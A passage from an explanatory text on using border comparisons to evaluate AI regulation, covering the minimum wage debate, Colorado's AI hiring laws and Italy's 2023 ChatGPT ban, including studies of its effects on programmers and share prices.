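Economists learned most of the strengths and weaknesses of border designs while arguing about the minimum wage. On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. *Minimum Wages and Employment* (David Card and Alan Krueger, 1994) used surveys of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania, taken shortly before the rise and again late that year. Standard theory predicted that New Jersey's restaurants would cut jobs.

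| Full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Eastern Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |
| **Estimated effect** | | | **+2.76** |

The +2.76 estimate, calculated from unrounded data, had a standard error of 1.36, so it was significantly above zero by the usual test. But employment in New Jersey hardly changed, and most of the estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. That part is an effect of the law only if employment in New Jersey would have fallen as much without it. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records from restaurants in the same area and found that New Jersey had lost jobs relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with government payroll data that showed little or no effect.

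In *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders*, Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich (2010) extended the comparison from a single border to all state borders. They tracked restaurant jobs from 1990 to 2006 in 316 pairs of adjacent counties on opposite sides of a state line. In 288 of the pairs, the two minimum wages differed at some point. A 10 percent higher minimum wage was associated with about 1.8 percent fewer restaurant jobs when they compared counties across the whole country, but with about 0.2 percent more, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they compared each county only with its partner. They concluded that the national result reflected regional differences in job growth rather than an effect of the minimum wage.

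The border estimate is less precise than it sounds. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 percent to a gain of about 2.1 percent, which barely includes the national figure.

Neumark, Ian Salas and Wascher (2014) objected that nobody had shown neighbours to be the best controls. They used a statistical method to select the counties whose employment had moved most like the treated county's, and found that the county across the border was often no better a match than counties far away. Dube, Reich and two co-authors answered in 2017 that adjacent counties do resemble each other more than distant ones. Then Priyaranjan Jha, Neumark and Antonio Rodriguez-Lopez (2022) kept the border design but replaced the county pairs with commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) that cross a state line, and the job losses reappeared.

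So two reasonable definitions of "next door" lead to opposite answers to a question that economists have studied for thirty years, with hundreds of borders and many changes in the law. Comparing neighbors assumes that they are similar. Researchers can test this assumption by checking whether outcomes on the two sides moved together before the rule, but AI researchers will have far fewer borders to check.

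### What the line has to do

Luke Keele and Rocío Titiunik's *Geographic Boundaries as Regression Discontinuities* (2015) sets out when comparing the two sides of a border can substitute for an experiment. Location must determine who faces the rule, and people and companies must not choose their side because of the rule. Nothing else that affects the outcome may change at the same border. Keele and Titiunik call violations of this last condition compound treatment.

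Keele and Titiunik's example shows how hard that last condition is to meet. During the 2008 presidential campaign, some New Jersey voters received Philadelphia television, which carried many campaign advertisements aimed at Pennsylvania, a swing state. Others received New York television, which carried almost none. But the line between the two television markets follows county boundaries, so local government changes there too. Keele and Titiunik therefore compared voters within a single school district that straddles the line, so that at least the schools were the same on both sides.

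Comparing places only by their distance to the border can mislead. Two Colorado businesses can each be a mile from a state line, one next to Utah and the other next to Kansas, and have little in common. A careful study also matches places that are near each other.

Taxes, wages and licensing rules all differ across a state line, so every state border fails the compound-treatment test in a single year of data. Difference-in-differences removes the effects of whatever stays constant over time, so only other changes at about the same time as the rule can still bias the comparison.

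Sorting can make a rule appear to change employers' practices when it has only caused some of them to move. Suppose each side of a border has 100 employers, 20 of which screen applicants with software. One state passes a strict rule, and 10 of its 20 software users move to the other state without changing anything else. The share of employers that use the software is now 10/90, or 11 percent, in the regulated state and 30/110, or 27 percent, in the other. The gap of 16 percentage points would look like a fall in use caused by the rule, though no employer has stopped using the software.

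Neighbours are also the states most likely to copy a law. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Future of AI Is in the States* that legislators promoting a new policy often cite competing states, especially adjacent ones. This copying, called policy diffusion, can remove the comparison group a year or two into the study.

### Which AI rules pass

A border design suits rules about AI that somebody uses on a particular person in a particular place.

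| Use of AI | What decides exposure | What could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Where the job is, or where the applicant lives | Chains that use one system in every state |
| Self-driving vehicles | The road | Companies choose which cities to serve |
| Diagnostic tools in clinics | Where the clinic treats the patient | Hospital groups and patients that cross the line |
| Software in schools | The school district or state | Families who move, though slowly |
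| Police facial recognition | The police force's jurisdiction | Forces that borrow a neighbour's system |
| A chatbot or model served from the cloud | Usually nothing local | The same model reaches both sides |

Rules for frontier developers fall in the last row. California's SB 53 may change how a company tests a model before release, but people in Nevada then get the same model as people in California, so comparing the two states would not show the law's effect. A government can make access to a cloud service differ across a border by blocking it, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, but this is rare.

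The cases in the other rows allow a fair comparison only with care. A city's ban on facial recognition binds only its own police force, which makes the border useful for comparison, but officers may still get results from forces across it. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in Austin and San Francisco, which restrict the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run photographs for them. Where this happens, a border comparison would understate how much the technology is still used on the side with the ban.

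States have written different rules for self-driving vehicles for more than a decade, and Mallinson and colleagues propose a research agenda that would use these differences to learn what AI policy does. They caution that companies can sort themselves into the states with the most favourable rules and then press other states to follow, and that states often implement the same law unequally. Comparing crash rates raises a more basic problem, because if companies bring their vehicles only to sunny cities with wide roads and friendly legislators, low crash rates there reflect the weather and the roads as well as the rules.

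The closest evidence on policing concerns facial recognition itself rather than a law about it. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Cities adopted the technology in different years, so those that had not yet adopted it could be compared with those that had. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and homicide, and with no wider racial gap in arrests for violent offences. A city that buys facial recognition may also hire detectives or install cameras in the same year, so the technology may not explain all of the difference. The result also can't simply be reversed to predict the effects of a ban, since a force that loses a tool after ten years has different habits from one that never had it.

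### Colorado's law that never began

Hiring, lending and housing decisions are local enough for a border design, and Colorado has tried to regulate them all. Its first attempt, SB 24-205 of May 2024, was the broadest state AI law in the country and was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It would have required companies that used AI as a substantial factor in important decisions to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and tell consumers about it (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

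Industry objected at once. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to write a replacement.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI bias law. It argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and violated free speech by forcing systems to produce the state's preferred views, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's AI rules. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to a pause, and a judge ordered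 it on 27 April.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law would have taken effect. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. A company must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. They can also ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable".

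"Lighter" describes the new Colorado law's duties better than its coverage, which is wider in some ways. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* notes that the new law removes an exemption for banks, covers simpler software than the old one did, and probably applies to tools with a smaller role in the decision.

SB 24-205 never bound anyone, but it could still change what companies did. A company choosing a site for a ten-year lease in mid-2025 might have expected the law to cost it $100,000 a year and given it a 60 percent chance of taking effect. Colorado would then have looked $60,000 a year more expensive than a state without such a law. The company could reasonably have gone elsewhere, and the repeal in 2026 would not bring it back. Other companies had been preparing for the June deadline, as Chambers notes, and may keep the testing and paperwork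 they had already paid for.

These are anticipation effects of a treatment that never took effect. It is wrong to code Colorado as regulated from February 2026, because no duty applied, but the anticipation effects also make it wrong to code it as an ordinary unregulated state. For the same reason, Colorado should probably not serve as a donor in another jurisdiction's synthetic control after May 2024.

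### Did it drive startups away?

Many of the law's critics say it did. More than 300 business leaders have argued that regulation is pushing companies out of the state, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Its main figure comes from a Colorado chamber of commerce, which counted 98 companies that since 2019 had either left Colorado or considered it and gone elsewhere.

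That count begins five years before the law existed. If the losses came at a steady rate, about 70 of the 98 happened before May 2024. The count also omits companies that moved in. Polis says "far more" are moving in than leaving, but PYMNTS gives no number for that. The complaints cover paid sick leave, pay transparency and environmental reviews as well as AI, so this is a compound treatment.

The best-known departure is Palantir, a data analysis company that came to Denver from California in 2020 and moved its headquarters to Miami in early 2026. It had named the AI law in securities filings as a possible burden. Companies list many such burdens because leaving one out can get them sued, so the filings show that Palantir had noticed the law, but not that it left because of it. Moving also would not have helped much, because both versions of the law apply to anyone who does business in Colorado,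 wherever the head office is.

The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group in the state, published much larger numbers. It forecast that SB 24-205 would reduce employment by as many as 30,359 jobs in 2030 through its effect on the technology sector, and by roughly 40,000 through its effect on companies that use AI.

The institute started from the 2018 study of venture deals after the GDPR by Jia, Jin and Wagman, and assumed that Colorado would lose 17 percent of the growth in its venture investment, as Europe had lost 17 percent of its deals relative to America. That would cut expected growth of $292 million by about $50 million and leave the state with 328 fewer jobs in 2030. When the institute used the study's figure for the fall in money raised per deal, 39.6 percent, the loss came to 764 jobs. It then applied a cut of about 40 percent to the technology sector's whole contribution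 to economic growth, which raised the loss to 30,359 jobs. Nothing in the GDPR study supports that last step, which multiplies the result by forty. The figure of 40,000 comes from assuming that the law would raise costs by 1 percent in six industries.

The law may still have driven startups out of Colorado. A proper test would be a triple difference, like the one for venture deals after the GDPR. It would count new AI companies in Colorado and in similar states before and after May 2024, and compare those that make software for hiring, lending or insurance, which the law covered, with those that don't. A fall in both groups would suggest another cause, such as the other regulations or a general move to Texas. One of the executives whom PYMNTS quotes as ready to leave, for example, builds supersonic aircraft rather than software for hiring, lending or insurance. Until somebody runs this test,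 the claim that the law drove startups away is unproven, and the published numbers are not good evidence for it.

### Designing a study of the new law

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers can still plan a study before the results exist.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* protects job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone whom a company doing business there assesses for an opportunity in the state. Whether the law applies therefore depends on where the applicant lives and where the job is, not on the employer's address. A warehouse in Cheyenne, Wyoming, whose owner also does business in Colorado has to comply when someone from Fort Collins applies. The study should therefore compare vacancies, not companies, and for vacancies in the neighboring state it should count only applicants who live there too.

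Chains are harder to handle. A retailer with one hiring system may apply Colorado's rules in every state, which is a spillover onto the comparison group. If a share q of the affected vacancies across the border change in the same way, then

border estimate = (1 − q) × true effect

With a true effect of 10 points and q = 0.6, the border comparison shows an effect of 4 points. Employers that operate in a single state avoid this problem, but fewer of them use screening software. The study should include both groups and report their results separately. Colorado helps here because it has no small-business exemption, while California's new rules cover only businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out.

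Someone also has to decide which tools a law covers. New York City's hiring law left this largely to employers, and nearly all of those that answered researchers' letters said the law did not apply to them. Colorado's draft rules make that claim harder to sustain. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that the August draft offered two tests, and that the choice between them would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered. The October draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Crenshaw, who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer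 may reach the same answer independently. That is a fair legal objection, but the presumption is still useful to an evaluator because it gives a clearer idea of how many employers should be complying.

Colorado's geography makes it hard to find suitable border counties for this study. Denver is about 90 miles from the nearest state line, and most of the border runs through mountains or farmland.

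| Colorado side | Other side | Main towns |
|---|---|---|
| Larimer and Weld counties | Laramie County, Wyoming | Fort Collins and Greeley; Cheyenne |
| La Plata County | San Juan County, New Mexico | Durango; Farmington |
| Mesa County | Grand County, Utah | Grand Junction; Moab |
| Prowers County | Hamilton County, Kansas | Lamar; Syracuse |

The first two pairs come closest to a shared labour market. Grand Junction and Moab are about two hours apart by road, and few people look for work in both. Jha and colleagues raised this objection to county pairs, and it is stronger in the West, where counties are huge. A finding from Fort Collins may also not hold in Denver, so the study should add a statewide comparison. That comparison can't include California, whose own rules on automated decisions start on the same day. It should also exclude Connecticut, which passed rules on AI in hiring in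 2026.

The main outcome has to be measurable on both sides of the border. The law's notices will exist only in Colorado, so counting them would measure compliance but not allow a comparison. One candidate is the gap in callback rates between matched fictitious applicants who differ only in the race or sex suggested by their names. If the gap falls from 3 percentage points to 1 in Colorado and from 3 to 2.5 across the border, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5 points. To measure the law's burdens, the study could record how long vacancies stay open and whether employers drop their software.

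Other changes on 1 January limit which outcomes can be compared. Colorado raises its minimum wage for inflation every year on that date and several of its neighbours do not, so the number of people hired is a poor measure because the wage rise could also affect it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a second AI law with the same start date, which requires chatbot operators to protect minors and to tell users they are talking to software. That law should have little effect on callbacks unless a recruiter uses a chatbot for first interviews.

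The best baseline is the year before May 2024. December 2026, the last month before the law starts, is a poor one because employers will have had two and a half years to prepare for one version of the law or another. Archived job advertisements and payroll data cover the earlier period, but researchers can't measure past callback rates by sending fictitious applications now. They have until 31 December 2026 to collect a callback baseline, and they should describe the result as the effect of the law's start, beyond any changes employers had already made.

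The law takes effect before enforcement can begin. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers the replacement law, and xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. If the rules became final on 15 December, xAI filed on 12 January and the court ruled on 1 April, nothing an employer did before 16 April could ever lead to a penalty. As with the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the gap may help separate the effect of enforcement from that of the text.

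Enforcement may stay weak even then. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Federal law may also preempt, or override, even the lighter version, according to a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026.

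From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how often it let companies fix a violation within 60 days instead. These reports would let researchers measure the strength of enforcement directly. But the section that requires them expires on 1 January 2030, so there may be only two.

### Why more employers add little

Suppose the researchers recruit 1,000 employers in 20 border counties, 50 in each. Employers in one county share a labour market, a few large software suppliers and the same local news, so the second employer partly repeats what the first has already shown. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an average:

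design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of employers per county and ρ is the within-cluster correlation, the share of all variation between employers that comes from differences between counties. Dividing the number of employers by the design effect gives the effective sample, the number of unrelated employers that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.05:

| Counties | Employers per county | Total employers | Design effect | Effective sample |
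|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 25.95 | 385 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |

Recruiting 1,000 more employers in new counties adds 290 to the effective sample, while recruiting 9,000 more in the original 20 counties adds only 95. The effective sample from those 20 counties can't exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400, no matter how many employers the researchers recruit there.

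Even 400 is too high, because all the Colorado counties share one state. In the invented survey of Maine's businesses, ρ for the whole state was only 1² / (1² + 10²), or about 0.01. But with 10,000 businesses the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.0099, or about 100, so they provide about as much information as 100 unrelated businesses.

Statistical software offers "clustered" standard errors that are supposed to allow for this. They are calculated from how much clusters with the same treatment differ from one another, so they need a fair number of clusters both with and without the rule. When only one state has the rule, there is no other state with the rule to compare it with, and the reported error is usually much too small. Card and Krueger's standard error of 1.36 has a related problem, because it treats 410 restaurants as independent when they belonged to only two states.

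Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber (2011) proposed addressing this by estimating the size of statewide swings from states that changed nothing, much as the placebo tests for California's tobacco programme did. For Colorado, researchers could repeat the border comparison for Kansas and every other usable state. With 40 such states, the p-value could be as low as 1/41, or about 0.02, but only for a large effect. If these placebo tests commonly produced gaps of 2 points, the 1.5-point reduction in the callback example would be indistinguishable from chance, whether the study included 1,000 employers or 10,000. A second state adopting Colorado's rule would improve precision more than any number of extra employers in Fort Collins.

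## What did Italy's ban on ChatGPT show?

Comparing places on either side of a border usually doesn't work for a chatbot, because the same service is available on both sides. But ChatGPT was blocked in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023, while people in France and Austria kept using it. Three teams compared Italy with its neighbours, and their estimates of the ban's effect on programmers' output range from a halving to no change.

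### From the order to the return

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order for OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train the model. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the case, gives as further grounds that some of ChatGPT's information was false and that the service did not check users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

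Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions on 11 April. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven. Among other things, it had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false information, and ask users in Italy their age. The other two, a plan for stricter age checks and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, as Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

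### Why researchers valued the ban

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no press report before the ban that one was likely, so anticipation effects should be small. These effects are a problem for every study of the EU's AI Act. Confounding is also less likely because the authority acted to protect privacy, not in response to changes in Italian productivity or share prices.

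The ban covered all of Italy from a single date, and neighbouring countries were under the same EU privacy law. Most importantly, the ban was temporary, so any change it caused should fade once access returned, whereas a decline already under way would probably continue.

Most of the research uses GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public action, so researchers can follow a country's programmers day by day. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample and reached a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers more users over a much longer period.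 Bertomeu's team studied share prices instead.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Window | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 GitHub users | Austria, France | Two business days before the ban, two during it | Whether a user published a software release that day | About 50% less likely, among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | Four business days before, four during | Whether a user produced any output that day | No significant change overall; gains for less experienced users |
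| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes per week | 6.4% lower during the ban; 15.2% lower for novices |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023 | 228 Italian listed companies and 228 similar ones | Rest of the EU, UK | 31 March to 28 April | Share returns of companies highly exposed to AI | About 9% lower |

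### What fell by 50 percent

The 50 percent in the first paper refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of the users who listed a company or other organisation published a release, and the estimated effect of the ban was a drop of 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained about 960 such users in Italy, so that drop amounts to about 12 fewer people publishing a release each day for two days.

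Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups, users with and without an organisation. Only this one of the eight results was significant. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The tests overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Still, the first paper is weak evidence that Italian programmers produced half as much. In the 2024 paper, releases are one part of a broader measure of output.

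### Why the larger studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the window. They argue that software projects take weeks, so four days may miss most of the effect. Their own results weaken this explanation, because they still found a fall of 8.7 percent when they kept only the first week of the ban. The 2024 paper's estimate for nearly the same week is a 2.7 percent rise in the share of users who produced something, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to +9 percent.

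The length of the period before the ban does matter. Averaging the weekly estimates from Bonabi's team gives this picture:

| Period | Italian output relative to France and Portugal (last week before the ban = 100) |
|---|---|
| Five to eight weeks before the ban | 104.2 |
| Last four weeks before | 99.3 |
| Four weeks of the ban | 95.3 |
| Four weeks after | 100.8 |

Italy's output was already falling before the ban, although none of the weekly differences was statistically significant. Output during the ban was 6.4 percent lower than in the eight weeks before it, and about 4 percent lower than in the last four of those weeks. The recovery is the best evidence that the ban caused at least part of the fall, because a decline that began before the ban would not have reversed in the week that ChatGPT came back.

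The 2024 paper's main model lets Italy and the comparison countries follow separate straight-line trends, but eight days is little data for estimating those trends. Without them, the overall estimate becomes a statistically significant rise of about 5 percent. The main model shows a significant fall in how often Italians closed "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks), but this fall disappears without the trends.

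Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measure output by whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi's team models the number of actions, which gives the busiest developers the most weight. The two approaches can give different results on the same data. Suppose nine developers each save one change to their code per week and a tenth saves 91, for a total of 100. During a ban, the nine save two each and the tenth saves 73. The total falls by 9 percent, even though nine of the ten developers save more changes and the number of active developers stays the same.

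The 2024 results hold up when any one of the three comparison countries is left out, so the choice of neighbours is probably not the main problem. Easter may be a bigger one, because the four days studied fell in the week before it, when Italians and their neighbours may take different days off. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran the same analysis on the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist. The output of less experienced Italians appeared to rise by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points during the ban. The 2022 estimate is imprecise and not significantly different from zero, but it is close enough to the estimate for the ban that Easter could explain the apparent gain. The evidence on quality is stronger. Less experienced users had more of their proposed changes accepted during the ban, and that gain was about twice as large as in 2022 and remained statistically significant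 after a correction for multiple tests.

Bonabi's team found the opposite for beginners, a 15.2 percent drop in output. The other study counts accounts opened since 2017, about half its sample, as beginners, while Bonabi's team counts only the newest quarter of accounts. This difference probably doesn't resolve the conflict, because the middle half of Bonabi's sample also showed a small, statistically insignificant drop rather than a gain.

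**Standard errors.** All three GitHub papers calculate their margins of error as if each developer were a separate test, although only one country had a ban. Another placebo test in the 2024 paper shows why this is a problem. Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that the ban had begun a week early and found a statistically significant fall in accepted changes among Italian users overall. The fall was larger than the rise they estimated for the real ban. Something other than a ban had moved Italy's figures relative to its neighbours', and averaging over tens of thousands of users did not remove the difference. Bonabi's team could have repeated its analysis as if France or Portugal had imposed the ban, but with three countries the smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

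The evidence suggests that total activity fell modestly until ChatGPT returned, but it does not establish whether beginners gained or lost. The GitHub records are public, so one team could run every reasonable combination of time window, comparison countries and outcome, and publish the full range of results. That range would reflect the uncertainty better than any of the published standard errors.

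### Share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues compared companies in information and professional services, where AI can do more of the work, with other companies, in Italy and abroad. The Italian companies in those sectors did about 9 percent worse during the ban. The result was similar when the researchers used only British companies as the comparison. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

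A 9 percent loss is far too large to be the direct cost of a month without ChatGPT. A company that earns 5 percent of its market value in a year would lose only about 0.4 percent of that value if it made no profit for a month. Investors must have feared something more lasting, or reacted to something else. Share prices also did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu's team suggests that the ban had damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. That is possible, but unrelated bad news for a few large Italian technology companies would explain the lack of recovery equally well, since the analysis weights companies by market value.

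*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), makes a better comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. News about a company should therefore affect both groups. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban, and accuracy fell. Software that detects AI-written text also indicated that they were using AI less, which makes the ban a more convincing explanation for these changes.

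### Getting around the block

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or Tor, which hides where a connection comes from. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the increase in VPN searches and Tor use with a form of synthetic control, using other EU countries as the comparison. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale, but the effect faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was about 9 percent higher that week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

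Searches for VPNs don't show how many people got around the ban. Freelance programmers could install a VPN in minutes, but many companies forbid VPNs on office networks, so the ban probably affected employees more.

What this does to the estimates depends on the question. A government that wants to know what a ban costs should use the 6.4 percent as it stands, because people will evade real bans too. Someone who wants to know what ChatGPT was worth to its users has to adjust it:

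effect of the ban = share of developers who actually lost ChatGPT × effect of losing it

Suppose half of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a fifth of those got around the block. Then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of developers would have lost access, and the effect on each of them would be 6.4 / 0.4 = 16 percent. None of the studies measured either share.

The adjustment also assumes that evading the ban takes no time. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that releases dropped because developers were spending time getting around the ban. In that case, some of the drop came from developers who kept their access, and the calculation overstates what ChatGPT was worth.

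Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN yet. But the surge in searches came on the first working day, so many people may already have been evading the ban that week.

The ban also left other AI tools available, including GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. The 2024 paper lists Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude as alternative chatbots that Italians could still use, but Bonabi's team reports that neither had launched in Europe. Bonabi's team is right at least about Bard, which did not launch in the EU until July 2023.

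### What nobody measured

These studies estimate the short-run harm from losing a tool. They don't measure whether the order did what the authority wanted, such as giving people more control over their data or keeping children off the service. Bertomeu's study estimated only costs, though his university, WashU, quotes him as saying that regulators should always weigh costs against benefits and that his data show what can go wrong when they don't.

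Comparing Italy with its neighbours would not have measured the privacy benefits well anyway. OpenAI applied many of its changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so any benefits would have spilled over to the comparison countries. More useful evidence would be how many people objected to the use of their data, how many false statements OpenAI corrected, and how many children the age check stopped. (The first version relied on whatever age users typed in.)

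The ban is also weak evidence about the effects of a permanent rule. Most people expected ChatGPT to come back, so a developer could postpone a difficult task for a few weeks. A permanent ban might do less harm if developers switched to other tools, or more if companies moved their programming teams abroad.

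## What if one jurisdiction's rule changes conduct elsewhere?

OpenAI applied many of its changes for Italy across Europe, so researchers could no longer use France to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the order against ChatGPT. Companies spread rules this way when they follow one jurisdiction's law everywhere. Governments also spread rules by copying one another's laws, and several copied laws may provide only as much evidence as one.

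### When governments copy one another

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between the customs of several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently, since ten societies that had borrowed them from one source would count as only one observation. Researchers call this Galton's problem. It applies to US state laws, many of which were not developed independently, as *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) points out.

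Statistical evidence is mixed on whether US states follow their neighbours in adopting AI laws. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* covers 1,116 state AI bills introduced between 2020 and 2025, of which 175 became law. It preliminarily finds that enactments in neighbouring states significantly predict a state's own. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found no significant link between a state's adoption of AI legislation and adoption by its geographic or ideological neighbours.

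The two results may not conflict. Parinandi's team studied 2018 to 2022, when only 27 AI bills passed. In a further test of how far bills advanced, the supplement to *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* reports a neighbour coefficient of −0.494 with a standard error of 0.551. If these are log odds, as in the main analysis, the 95 percent interval runs from about a fifth of the usual odds to 1.8 times those odds, which is wide enough to include a moderate neighbour effect.

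A link between neighbours also doesn't prove copying, since neighbours share industries, voters and news. The wording of bills is better evidence. Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the text of more than 600 state AI bills. Much of the similarity came from states reintroducing their own earlier bills or filing duplicates in one session, and states reused other states' bills from earlier sessions only to a limited extent. Guidance for schools shows more direct borrowing. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) traces identical passages in West Virginia's and Utah's documents to a template from the organisation TeachAI.

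The frontier laws are the clearest case. New York's RAISE Act originally had higher fines and barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Phillips-Robins and Singer recount that after the legislature passed it, Governor Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's. The final version adopts most of California's legislative findings and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently coordinated set.

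Three such laws give much less information than three independent ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.8, the design-effect formula used for the border counties gives

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent laws. The true correlation may be even higher, because the three states regulate largely the same companies.

Copying does help researchers by giving them several examples of the same treatment. If Wyoming copied Colorado's law on automated hiring decisions word for word, its employers and applicants would provide a second, mostly separate test. The frontier laws don't provide a second test of this kind.

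### How the reason for copying affects the comparison

Political scientists usually give four reasons why governments copy one another's rules: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. Each can distort a comparison between places with the rule and places without it.

**Learning** means that a government adopts a rule because it seems to have worked elsewhere. The states that adopt it are then likely to be those with the most to gain, so their results overstate what the rule would do in the states that declined. Governments can also mistake luck for a rule's effect. Suppose ten states try ten different rules that all do nothing, and each evaluation has a standard error of 2 points. The best of the ten results will show a benefit of about 3 points on average, but other states that copy that rule will get no benefit.

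Under **competition**, a government reacts because it fears losing business or hopes to win some. Suppose a state loses five startups because of a new rule, and its neighbour responds with a tax credit that creates five. Comparing the two states shows a loss of ten, twice the rule's true effect. If the neighbour adopts the same rule instead, both states lose five and the comparison shows no effect.

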